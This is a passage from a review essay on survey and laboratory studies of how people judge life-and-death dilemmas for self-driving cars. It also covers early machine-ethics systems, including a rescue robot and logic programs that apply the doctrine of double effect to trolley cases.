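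On the sliders, the most common position still favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. For gender, fitness, staying on course, and passengers against pedestrians, the most common position was the middle, meaning equal treatment, but these preferences had already been weak in the dilemmas. Social status was the only clear difference between the two methods. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly asked for equal treatment on the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed a bias that visitors would not want a car to act on.

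The site started each slider where the visitor's forced choices suggested it belonged, rather than in the middle, which could have pulled the final answers towards those choices. Awad and colleagues therefore looked separately at the people who had moved each slider, and found the same pattern. For at least one factor, only 190,862 people had moved the slider, about a third of the total. The starting positions make the result for status more convincing, because visitors moved away from their earlier answers, but they make the result for age less convincing.

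### What an equal car would do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality. An impartial car would ignore age and gender, but impartiality alone doesn't determine what it should do. The car could be impartial by staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next.

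These rules can lead to different results. Suppose a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and can save one of them by swerving left or the other by swerving right. If it stays on course, both die. If it picks at random among all three options, both die a third of the time. A car programmed to be impartial and also to save lives would pick at random between left and right.

To find out which rules people accept, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 people nine dilemmas each, about age, gender and status. The third option was always one of the three specific rules. Respondents chose it in 68% of cases overall. The share was 76% when the rule was to do nothing, 67% for a random choice and 61% for alternation. Respondents chose the third option much less often in dilemmas about age than in those about gender, and the gap was wider than in the earlier studies.

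| Option that avoids ranking the victims | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, first study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, second study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Do nothing, choose at random, or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not account for all of the decline. Even so, the exchange largely settles the question of gender. Most people do not want cars to favour women, and the forced choice made it seem that they do. The same is true of status, where the critics' surveys and the Moral Machine's own sliders gave the same result. The preference for saving more lives persisted in every version that tested it.

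Many people want cars to spare the young, but whether they are a majority depends on the alternative offered. The specific rules are probably a better guide for policy because they describe something a car could do, whereas "treat both equally" lets a respondent approve of equality without picturing either death. If so, the Moral Machine was more accurate about age than its critics first suggested.

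### Braking in lane when the outcome is uncertain

In all of these studies, death was certain. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, removed that certainty. In their first experiment, 872 people read about a pedestrian who suddenly appears in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in its lane and risk hitting the pedestrian, or brake while swerving to the right and risk hitting a bystander on the pavement.

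The probability of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. For the bystander, it was 50% in some versions, and in others the car could not estimate it. Staying in lane endangers only the pedestrian and swerving endangers only the bystander, so if the collisions would be equally serious, a car that minimizes expected harm should choose the manoeuvre less likely to cause a collision. When the bystander's risk is 50%, the car should stay in its lane if the pedestrian's risk is 20%, swerve if it is 80%, and could do either if it is 50%.

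According to *To crash or swerve?*, a summary by the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), more than 85% of people chose to stay in the lane, and about 70% still did when the bystander's risk was unknown. Nobody swerved when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, respondents considered staying more acceptable than swerving, although the expected harm was the same. Meder and colleagues found that preferences varied considerably with the stated probabilities, but they conclude that people regard braking in lane as a reasonable default even where it does not minimize expected loss.

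In hindsight, people also judged the default of staying in the lane more favourably than swerving. In a second experiment, 766 people judged what the car should have done after learning what happened. If it had stayed in its lane, their views were the same whether or not it had hit anyone. If it had swerved, about 40% preferred swerving when nobody was hurt, but fewer than 20% did when the car had hit someone. People would therefore judge a manufacturer whose cars swerve to reduce expected harm most harshly when the manoeuvre failed.

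On the Moral Machine, staying on course was the weakest of the nine preferences. One likely reason for the difference is that the car in Meder and colleagues' study could avoid the pedestrian only by leaving the road and endangering a bystander who had not stepped into traffic. Their results may reflect a wish to protect people on the pavement as much as a preference for staying in lane.

### Five people at a lower risk against one

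When each option threatens one person, participants can compare only the probabilities of harm. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) also varied the number of people. They ran three studies with 1,011 Americans, each of whom judged one dilemma. Krügel (2024) reports the results in a doctoral thesis, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*.

The first study compared the standard trolley case with a version in which the five people had a 1% chance of getting out of the way. In the standard case, 92% of participants would sacrifice the one person, compared with 91% in the other. The second study raised the chance of escape to 20%, 50% and 80%. If *q* is the probability that the trolley kills the five, letting it run causes 5*q* expected deaths and diverting it causes one. The two are equal when *q* is 0.2, as in the version with an 80% chance of escape.

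| Five people's chance of escape | Expected deaths if the trolley runs on | Expected deaths if it is diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 1 | 1 |

Support for diverting the trolley fell gradually as the chance of escape rose, reaching 49% in the last version, about what one would expect from people with no reason to prefer either side. If respondents had strictly minimized expected deaths, support would have stayed close to unanimous until that point. Some respondents therefore stopped choosing to sacrifice the one person even when doing so would still have reduced expected deaths.

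In their third study, Krügel and Uhl moved the problem to an ordinary road, where an empty self-driving car approaches a narrowing and must pass closer to either five road workers or one. The risk to the one worker was always 1%, and the risk to the five was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. When the risks were equal, 90% of respondents thought the single worker should bear the risk, and that share again declined gradually as the risk to the five fell. Krügel describes the judgments as virtually identical to those about the trolley.

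These studies count against some critics' expectation that risk would abruptly change people's judgments, but they are too small to show that the change of setting made no difference. The 1,011 participants were divided among ten scenarios, about 100 each, so a gap of ten percentage points between two scenarios could easily have gone undetected.

### Where to drive between two other vehicles

Krügel and Uhl later removed the emergency from the scenario. A representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany saw a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users, and each person moved the car left or right to where they thought it should drive. Moving it closer to one road user made a collision with that road user more likely, and the total risk was lowest exactly in the middle. Across 29 versions of the picture, the researchers varied how many people were in the other cars,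 whether a cyclist was on the right, and whether the respondent was riding in the self-driving car.

On average, people placed the car nearer to the vehicle with fewer occupants, so they accepted more collisions overall in exchange for less serious ones. An invented example shows how that can save lives. Suppose an empty self-driving car passes between a car with five people and a car with one, and any collision kills everyone in the car it hits. If it drives in the middle of the road, it hits each car ten times in 100,000 trips, causing 20 collisions and 60 deaths. If it keeps further from the fuller car, it might hit that car six times and the other 16 times, causing 22 collisions but only 46 deaths.

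The direction of the respondents' choices fits a concern for expected deaths, though it doesn't show that they found the position with the fewest. A follow-up study confirmed that people understood the middle was the safest position, so confusion is unlikely to explain the result. They also gave the cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant.

People positioned the car in much the same way when they imagined themselves inside it, although people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys had been reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them. Krügel takes this to mean that people will bear some risk themselves to prevent a more severe accident. That seems plausible, but accepting a slightly higher risk in a picture is easy, and participants in this study didn't have to say which car they would buy.

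The finding seems to hold across cultures. *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and found strikingly similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority departed from the principle of minimizing the probability of an accident. The national differences in the Moral Machine were largely in how strongly people favoured the young, women or those of high status, and such preferences are much less relevant to a question about spacing between vehicles.

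### Blame, age and what the car does afterwards

Other experiments kept the deaths certain and changed other details of the scenario. For *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 Swedes. In their scenario, a rock falls in front of a self-driving car, which can either hit the rock and kill everyone inside or swerve into the other lane and kill the pedestrians there. The number of passengers and the number of pedestrians each range from one to five.

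When everyone was an adult and nobody was at fault, 78% of choices sacrificed the passengers. The share was 61% in a group who read that the pedestrians were jaywalking, and 89% in a group who read that the pedestrians were children. The jaywalking result supports the exception for law-breakers that Bigman and Gray had found.

Habla and colleagues also estimated how the average respondent traded lives. In the version without fault, the first pedestrian counted for much more than one passenger, but each further pedestrian counted for about one. With a single pedestrian in the road, the average respondent would let the car hit the rock if it carried three passengers but would have it swerve if it carried four. With four passengers and two pedestrians, the respondent would again choose the rock. It took about two passengers to outweigh the first pedestrian if that pedestrian was a jaywalker,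 and about six if it was a child. Most choices saved the larger group, but only 20% of respondents saved it every time they could.

Even details that affect nobody's survival can matter. In another study in Krügel's thesis, 1,138 Americans chose between two options for a car. Sometimes one option specified that the car would stop after the crash, call the police and record what had happened. This information substantially changed which option people chose, although every collision was fatal. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) reports that people also found the same action less justifiable when a self-driving car took it than when a human driver did.

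### Passengers, pedestrians and observers

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged its dilemmas as outsiders, although real road users have a stake in the outcome. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) adapted the site's pictures and asked Americans to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. With one life on each side, 32.4% of participants in the passenger role chose to sacrifice the pedestrian, compared with 30.7% of observers and 22.8% of those in the pedestrian role. Participants somewhat favoured their own side, but most of those in the passenger role still chose to sacrifice themselves.

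The time limit made a larger difference. Among people given five seconds to answer, 21.5% sacrificed the pedestrian, compared with 36.5% of those given 30 seconds. Frank and colleagues attribute this to a switch from intuition to deliberation. However, they dropped anyone in the 30-second group who answered within seven seconds, and anyone in the five-second group who took longer than that. The comparison is therefore partly between quick and slow people, who may differ in other ways.

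Reversing the car's default path, so that it would hit a barrier unless it swerved into the pedestrian, had no significant effect. But in a later experiment with 302 people, moving the passenger from the front seat to the back made the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian 2.23 times as high. The passenger had no control over the car in either seat, and the picture showed no steering wheel. Respondents apparently held the person in the usual driver's seat more responsible, which suggests that a small choice by an illustrator can shift the results of a picture-based survey.

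Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, studied how people weigh self-interest against the number of lives at stake. Two experiments, with 325 and 365 people, set one passenger against one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Two more, with 312 and 388 people, set one pedestrian against the same range of passengers. Respondents consistently favoured the role they had been assigned, and some of that bias remained even at ten to one. But as the larger group grew, respondents from all three viewpoints became more willing to save it, and most of those who imagined being the passenger would sacrifice themselves for several pedestrians.

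Conversely, support for sacrificing a lone pedestrian grew with the number of people in the car. This conflicts with the German ethics commission's guidelines, which prohibit sacrificing people who create no traffic risk, such as pedestrians, for those who do.

Respondents might have offered their own lives only to avoid looking selfish. Mayer and colleagues checked this in a fifth experiment with an indirect questioning technique, which hides each person's answer but lets researchers estimate how many people agree overall. One such technique, the Crosswise Model, pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December". Respondents say only whether their answers to the two statements are the same or different.

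Suppose 70% of people would truly sacrifice themselves and one in six was born in those two months. Then about 37% should answer "both or neither" (0.7 × 1/6 + 0.3 × 5/6). Researchers who observe that 37% can calculate the 70% without knowing what any individual would do.

Mayer and colleagues found no sign that a wish to look good had led people to overstate their willingness to sacrifice themselves. Their technique can correct for people who hide their preferences, but not for people who misjudge how they would act with a car coming towards them.

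## Experiments on what people do in simulators and with real consequences

If people misjudge how they would act, machines that copy their survey answers will copy the mistake. Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting rule from choices people made on a website, without having to steer a car or hurt anyone. To get closer to real conduct, some researchers have put people in the driver's seat of a simulated car. Others have used a simpler choice with consequences that were real, or that participants believed were real.

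### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) argued that engineers should base a car's rules on decisions people make in the same setting. They had 105 people wear virtual-reality headsets and sit in a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles appeared out of a wall of fog, one in each lane, and participants, who could not brake, used the arrow keys to choose which to hit. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, single people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Participants had four seconds to choose in slow trials and one second in fast trials. Just before impact, the scene froze and faded to black.

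The researchers then looked for the simplest rule that could reproduce the choices. In a value-of-life model, each obstacle has a single value *v*, and the probability of sparing A instead of B depends on the difference between their values:

P(spare A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*v*_A − *v*_B))

The full model also allows for a preference for one lane or for the lane the car started in. In the slow trials a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicts that drivers who have to hit one of them will spare the boy 65.5% of the time. The researchers compared this model with a more detailed one and a cruder one, testing each on trials they had not used to fit it.

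| Model | Parameters | Accuracy with 4 seconds | Accuracy with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate parameter for every pair of obstacles | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One value for each obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One value for each of five categories | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that one-dimensional values describe such decisions adequately. The model in the last row gives a boy and a man the same value because both are single humans, yet it predicts almost as well as the model that distinguishes them. This suggests that most of the accuracy comes from predicting that drivers will hit objects to spare animals and animals to spare people, choices that hardly anyone would dispute.

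The disputes about age and gender concern choices between humans, on which there were few data. Only five of the slow trials required a choice between a man and a woman. Drivers sacrificed the man in four of them, although the model gave him a slightly higher value. The most detailed model had only about six trials for each pair of obstacles, so its poor performance doesn't prove that people rank everything on one scale. The researchers also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time, which probably raised its score a little.

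People were less consistent when they had one second to choose. When one lane was empty, they hit the only obstacle in 12.0% of fast trials, against 2.8% of slow ones, presumably by pressing the wrong key. Such slips could explain most of the drop in the 20-parameter model's accuracy. If people slip equally often when both lanes have an obstacle, the extra slips alone would lower it from 91.6% to about 84%, and it actually fell to 80.8%. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people value lives differently when they are in a hurry.

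Sütfeld and colleagues treat the errors as an argument for leaving such decisions to algorithms, and note that real emergencies usually allow less than a second. This fits badly with their proposal that cars should copy what people do in the same situation, because people sometimes press the wrong key and cars should not copy those mistakes. The choices people made when given four seconds are a better model for cars, but they are closer to considered judgments than to what a driver does in a crash.

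The experiment also left out the driver's own safety and did not examine how choices change with the number of victims. *Human Decisions in Moral Dilemmas are Largely Described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber and colleagues, 2019) added both to a similar two-lane task, along with pavements and people of different ages. Drivers generally spared the larger number, and the other features had limited influence. Sütfeld and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier study, in which people in the cab of a virtual trolley had 2.5 seconds to react and saved the group in 96% of trials.

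Whether virtual reality changes people's choices seems to depend on the dilemma. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) presented the footbridge case both in writing and in virtual reality. According to Sütfeld and colleagues, about 10% endorsed pushing the man in the written version, while participants in virtual reality pushed him in up to 70% of trials. For traffic dilemmas, however, *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies in which virtual reality and text produced largely the same choices. Perhaps the medium matters more in the footbridge case because pushing a man is a repellent physical act, whereas changing lanes is not repellent in itself.

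A cheap written survey may therefore do nearly as well as a simulator for traffic dilemmas, but participants in both know that nobody will be hurt.

### Five mice or one

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, found that people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical version of it. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, made the same comparison for trolley cases.

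Their participants were students at Ghent University in Belgium. One group rated online, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice a few to save more in ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each of these students came alone to a laboratory containing two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. In the laboratory, 192 students faced this choice, and another 83 read a description of it and said whether they would press the button.

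Of those who only read about the mice, 34% said they would let the five receive the shock, compared with 16% who did so in the laboratory. The written version therefore predicted what most people would do, but it overestimated the rate of inaction by about a factor of two. Both groups came from the same pool of students, though the paper doesn't report whether they were randomly assigned.

The ratings of the ten dilemmas were less useful for predicting what an individual would do. Among students who read about the mice, each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14. In the laboratory the figure was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1, the value that would indicate no relationship. Measures of empathy and psychopathy did not predict the laboratory decision either. People whose ratings were more favourable to sacrifice did report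 less doubt and discomfort about that decision.

Bostyn and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Only about 31 students let the five mice receive the shock, and the published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory figure. That range includes both no relationship and the 2.14 from the written version. After Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data, Bostyn (2019) acknowledged that the study could not settle this point.

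The original paper also reports a Bayesian analysis that favoured no relationship by 5.6 to one. But the alternative hypothesis allowed for very large effects, including a twelvefold change in the odds for each point, so a modest relationship was bound to look unlikely.

Timing may also have widened the gap between the two groups. Students in the written group answered the mouse question right after the ten dilemmas, when staying consistent was easy, while the others had a week or two to forget their answers.

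It is also unclear whether the students believed the shocks were real. Afterwards, they told the researchers they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. Only 12 had been completely certain, and excluding the sceptics did not change the results. Hindsight may have inflated the 55%, because the students had all seen the timer reach zero without a shock before they answered.

Bostyn's group published a replication in 2025. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, describes the results of the work with mice as mixed.

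### Shocks to people

The same group then replaced the mice with people and made the shocks real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025) tested 794 participants in two studies. Each participant met three people who were working with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder. The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, according to Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

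This time the hypothetical answers did predict behaviour. The relationship was moderate according to the research paper and "only very modest" according to Bostyn's popular account, so the answers seem to carry some information about what a person will do, but not much. This experiment had four times as many participants as the mouse experiment, which makes it the better evidence. The sex of the people who might receive the shock made no significant difference, which agrees with Bigman and Gray's finding that most people want cars to ignore gender.

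Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to share out the pain. Bostyn adds that people's first decisions did not help predict their second. This is compatible with two thirds repeating their choice if one option is much more popular than the other. If 80% of people choose it each time, regardless of what they did before, about a third will switch.

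A single dilemma cannot reveal this concern for sharing harm over time, and the Moral Machine did not measure it. It could matter for cars, because a manufacturer's software will make the same kind of decision many times. The alternating rule that Paulo and colleagues tested is one way to program cars to spread harm this way.

The participants' reasons also show how little we can infer from a choice alone. Some wanted to reduce the total pain and others refused to cause any, as the textbook account of trolley cases would predict. But one let the pair take the shock because "they have each other", while the third person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another wanted to leave the matter to fate. Psychologists usually label acting as utilitarian and doing nothing as deontological, meaning based on duties or rights, so both of these participants would count as deontologists. *Untested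 Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticizes this labeling.

### Money and meals

Dickinson ran an online trolley experiment with money at stake instead of lives. The 301 participants saw bags of money on two tracks, each bag representing another participant's one-dollar bonus, and decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy the bags in its path. They judged 15 such scenarios, knowing that some of the decisions would be randomly chosen and carried out. All of them had answered hypothetical life-and-death versions four to five years earlier.

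People who had always chosen the smaller loss in the hypothetical cases were about 13 percentage points more likely to do so years later with money at stake. However, half of the scenarios behind this result had bags on only one track. Nobody needs to lose anything in those, so a wrong answer may only mean that someone was careless. In scenarios with bags on both tracks, the difference was seven points, and the evidence for it was weak. People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, in which it helps to check one's first answer, also chose the smaller loss more often. The link between the earlier and later choices may therefore partly reflect carefulness rather than a moral outlook.

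*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes an experiment by Gold, Pulford and Colman in which the stakes were meals for children at an orphanage in Uganda. Participants saw photographs and short biographies of the children, then decided whether five of them or one should lose meals, knowing that the actual donation depended on their choice. As in the mouse experiment, more people intervened than in a standard hypothetical trolley case. But the two cases also differed in who the victims were and what they stood to lose, so the real stakes may not explain the difference.

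All of these experiments had to keep the harm small, since no ethics committee would approve anything close to a fatal crash. They also gave people time to think and, apart from the doubts about the mice, a clear idea of what each choice would do. None of them tested a driver who has to act at once and might die.

### Do trolley cases need to resemble life?

The experiments are part of a wider dispute among psychologists about external validity. In *Revisiting external validity*, Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) made three criticisms of trolley cases. People often find the cases funny, which is a poor frame of mind for deciding whether to kill someone. The cases are also unrealistic and unlike the moral situations people usually meet, and they may not trigger the same mental processes as those situations.

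Some psychologists have responded by writing better dilemmas. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* presents a set based on historical events, which participants found more realistic and more engaging than trolley cases. That helps with the first two complaints, but it doesn't show that answers to the new dilemmas predict behaviour any better.

Other psychologists defend the trolley cases. Plunkett and Greene (2019) agreed that studying hypothetical judgments cannot replace studying real decisions, but argued that the mouse experiment rested on a misunderstanding of what trolley dilemmas do best. The usual defence, which Lin made, is that simple cases isolate causes as laboratory experiments do. Greene's comparisons of the switch and footbridge cases can isolate causes even if people's answers to neither case predict what anyone would do beside a real railway.

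This defence holds as long as the causes work the same way in other settings, but sometimes they don't. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, studied how judgments depend on the role of the person who acts, such as the driver in Foot's version or the bystander in Thomson's. When they moved the problem to a more familiar setting, the effect of the role reversed. An experimenter who had isolated that cause perfectly in the trolley case would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the familiar setting.

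Colman and colleagues (2019) replied to the mouse study that moral judgments are worth studying whether or not they match behaviour. The mouse study observed what students did in the laboratory but did not ask them what would be right there, and someone can think it right to press the button yet be unable to do it.

For self-driving cars, this objection is stronger than the argument about realism. An engineer who wants a car to do what people think it should do has no reason to prefer their behaviour in a crash to their judgment beforehand, since that behaviour also reflects panic and self-interest. Surveys that predict conduct poorly can therefore still be used for this purpose. The engineer has more reason to worry about results in which the judgments themselves changed with the wording or the setting.

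## Laboratory robots and programs given rescue dilemmas

All of these experiments tested people, but a few researchers have put a machine in the dilemma instead. Some built small robots that could save someone from an accident, and others wrote programs that apply a moral principle to determine whether an agent may divert the trolley. Psychologists have also asked whether people want a robot in that position to act as a person should.

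### A robot that simulates its options

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, had a small wheeled robot cross an arena without falling into a 60 cm square hole that existed only in software. A second robot stood in for a human. It could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole, and drove straight towards it.

The first robot relied on a "consequence engine", a program that simulates what would happen to both robots after each move the first could make. Every half second, it went through four steps:

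1. A tracking system reported where both robots were and which way they were heading.
2. The engine simulated about 30 possible moves, looking ten seconds ahead each time. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could fit 300 simulated seconds into each half second.
3. It scored the danger of each outcome for the robot and for the "human".
4. A rule compared the scores and selected a move.

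Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified example in which the robot has only four moves. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before the hole |
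| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the move that is least dangerous for the human. Here only "ahead and right" brings the human's score below 10, so the robot causes a collision even though it would have been perfectly safe standing still. To handle 30 moves, the researchers used a formula that favours moves towards the robot's destination and, when the human is in danger, gives more weight to moves towards the human.

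In every run of the experiment, the robot left its route and drove at the proxy human, whose collision avoidance turned it away from the hole. The researchers note that the rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They don't suggest that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* quotes a comment that the robot is "attending to one kind of moral consideration", namely consequences. This is a much weaker claim than saying the robot can choose the right action all things considered.

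### Two people heading for the hole

The team then added a second proxy human. Both proxies started at the same distance from the hole and headed for it, and the robot usually had time to save only one. Winfield (2014) reports in a blog post that the robot saved one proxy in 16 of the 33 runs, both in three, and neither in 14.

The robot had enough time to rescue a proxy in the 14 trials where it failed. Winfield watched the videos and saw that it sometimes "dithers", setting off towards one proxy, turning towards the other almost immediately, and reaching neither. On the simplified scale, heading for either proxy lowers that one's score from 10 to 4 and leaves the other's at 10, so the total is 14 either way. The engine also started afresh every half second and kept no record of which rescue the robot had begun, so nothing kept the robot on its first course.

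The successes were also due to chance. The proxies never started at exactly the same place or moment, and sometimes the engine detected danger to one slightly earlier. The robot then went to that one and, if there was time, to the other.

Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties, but they thought the choice of rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide whose life comes first, but a weaker reason to give the robot no way to stick to a choice, because hardly any ethical view prefers losing both people to saving either one. The dithering robot treats both proxies equally only by saving neither, like a car that stays on course and kills both the mother and the child. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already solved the problem of ties in his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot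 facing an exact tie picks at random and then doesn't hesitate.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove what the robot would do. They rebuilt the rescue as a program on a five-by-five grid, with the hole in the middle, and used a model checker, a tool that examines every possible run of a program. They verified that the robot always reached its destination. They could not verify that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. But they did verify that if the robot detected that someone was in danger and had a safe path to that person, the person never fell in.

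In this version, one of the two people was always safe and the other sometimes fell, although the researchers had not ranked the two. The robot couldn't tell that anyone was in danger until someone had moved, and its first move was always to the same far corner, because that was the safe square nearest its destination. From there, the hole blocked its way to the second person. A detail of route planning therefore determined who was at risk. The proof covered every run of the program, but someone still had to look at the results to notice this.

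Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other effort to give a real robot moral principles, by Anderson and Anderson. A later version of Vanderelst and Winfield's system ran on Nao humanoid robots and, according to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), simulated a sample of the possible moves instead of all of them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that its programmers had to write the scoring functions carefully so that the robot would choose correctly, and that checking such a robot's ethics takes expensive experiments.

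### A logic program at the switch

Other researchers left out the robot and programmed only the moral reasoning. In 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Moral Decision Making with ACORDA*, applied the doctrine of double effect to the switch case. Their version permits harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as an intended means to it. ACORDA is a logic-programming system, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The switch case runs like this:

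1. The programmer states that one person is on the side track and that the agent can either watch or throw the switch.
2. The system derives how each option ends. Watching leads to `die(5)`, which means that five people die. Throwing the switch leads to `save_men` together with `ni_kill(1)`, which means that the five survive and the agent kills one person unintentionally.
3. It discards any option that ends in `i_kill`, an intentional killing. Neither option does.
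4. It compares the deaths in the remaining options. Five is more than one, so it discards watching and is left with throwing the switch.

The footbridge case ends differently because its description labels the death `i_kill`. The third step discards pushing the man, and only watching remains.

A longer paper, Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, covers six cases.

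| Case | What saves the five | Label for the man's death | May the agent cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley turns onto a side track where a man is standing | Unintentional | Yes |
| Footbridge | The body of a man pushed off a bridge stops the trolley | Intentional | No |
| Loop | A man's body slows the trolley on a looping track | Intentional | No |
| Man in front | A heavy object slows the trolley, which first hits a man standing in front of it | Unintentional | Yes |
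| Drop man | A switch drops a man from a bridge into the trolley's path | Intentional | No |
| Collapse bridge | A switch brings down a bridge, which stops the trolley and kills the man on it | Unintentional | Yes |

All six verdicts match the majority judgments that the psychologist and legal scholar John Mikhail had reported. But the verdicts depend mostly on whether the code labels a killing intentional. In the switch case, the programmers simply wrote that the killing was unintentional. If we delete the letter *n* from `ni_kill`, the program forbids throwing the switch, although nothing about the trolley, the tracks or the people has changed. In the other five cases, the code labels the killing intentional if the thing that stops or slows the trolley is human. This rule is a reasonable stand-in for "using someone as a means", but the programmers devised it for cases whose accepted answers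 they already knew.

Pereira and Saptawijaya also had to adjust the code for one variant of the footbridge, in which either a man or a rock is next to the agent. The agent should push the rock if it is there and otherwise do nothing. The general rule for comparing deaths would have failed here because it compares all the possible endings with one another. The option of saving everyone with the rock would have ruled out doing nothing, even when only the man was there. They replaced it with a rule that discards any ending in which five people die while a rock is nearby. The new rule gives the right answer but is specific to cases with a rock.

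The loop case raises another difficulty because people disagree about the correct answer. Most of Mikhail's respondents judged it wrong to turn the trolley onto the loop, but most of those in Awad and colleagues' 42-country study chose to do so. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that most moral philosophers are also said to permit it. They therefore programmed a second principle, Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting *in order to* bring about a harm from acting *because* the harm will occur. It allows the agent to turn the trolley towards a man who is already on the loop, but not to turn it onto an empty loop and then push a man into its path. With this principle, the program permits turning the trolley in the original loop case. The program can match either set of answers, depending on which principle the programmer chooses.

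### Checking whether a death is a means

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, removed some of this dependence on labels. Their program works out for itself whether a death is a means or a side effect. They state the doctrine as a list of conditions, all of which an action has to meet:

- The action is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad effects by more than a set amount.
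- The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
- The agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

They left the last condition out of the code because it requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, which is hard to compute.

Their trolley is heading for two people, and the agent can divert it, which would save them but kill a third. Each death counts as −1 and the required margin is 0.5, so the net gain of one life meets the condition that the good outweigh the harm. The programmers also specify that the agent ought to save the two. A logical rule turns this known obligation into an intention to save them. Nothing in the description implies an intention to kill the third person, so the condition on intentions is also met.

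To test whether the third person's death is a means of saving the other two, the program deletes everything in its description that mentions the third person and checks whether the two would still survive. In the switch case they would, because the trolley still goes down the side track, so the death is a side effect. In the footbridge case nothing would stop the trolley, so the death is a means and the program rejects the push. The switch and footbridge cases get the same result on every other condition. The deletion test is nearly the same as Thomson's test for whether an agent "uses" someone.

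Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition of means far from perfect. In one of their examples, a bat breaks a window. Deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window, which makes the test's result hard to interpret. Still, the program does more than read off a label, because given a new arrangement of tracks and people, it could reach a verdict that its programmers had not worked out in advance.

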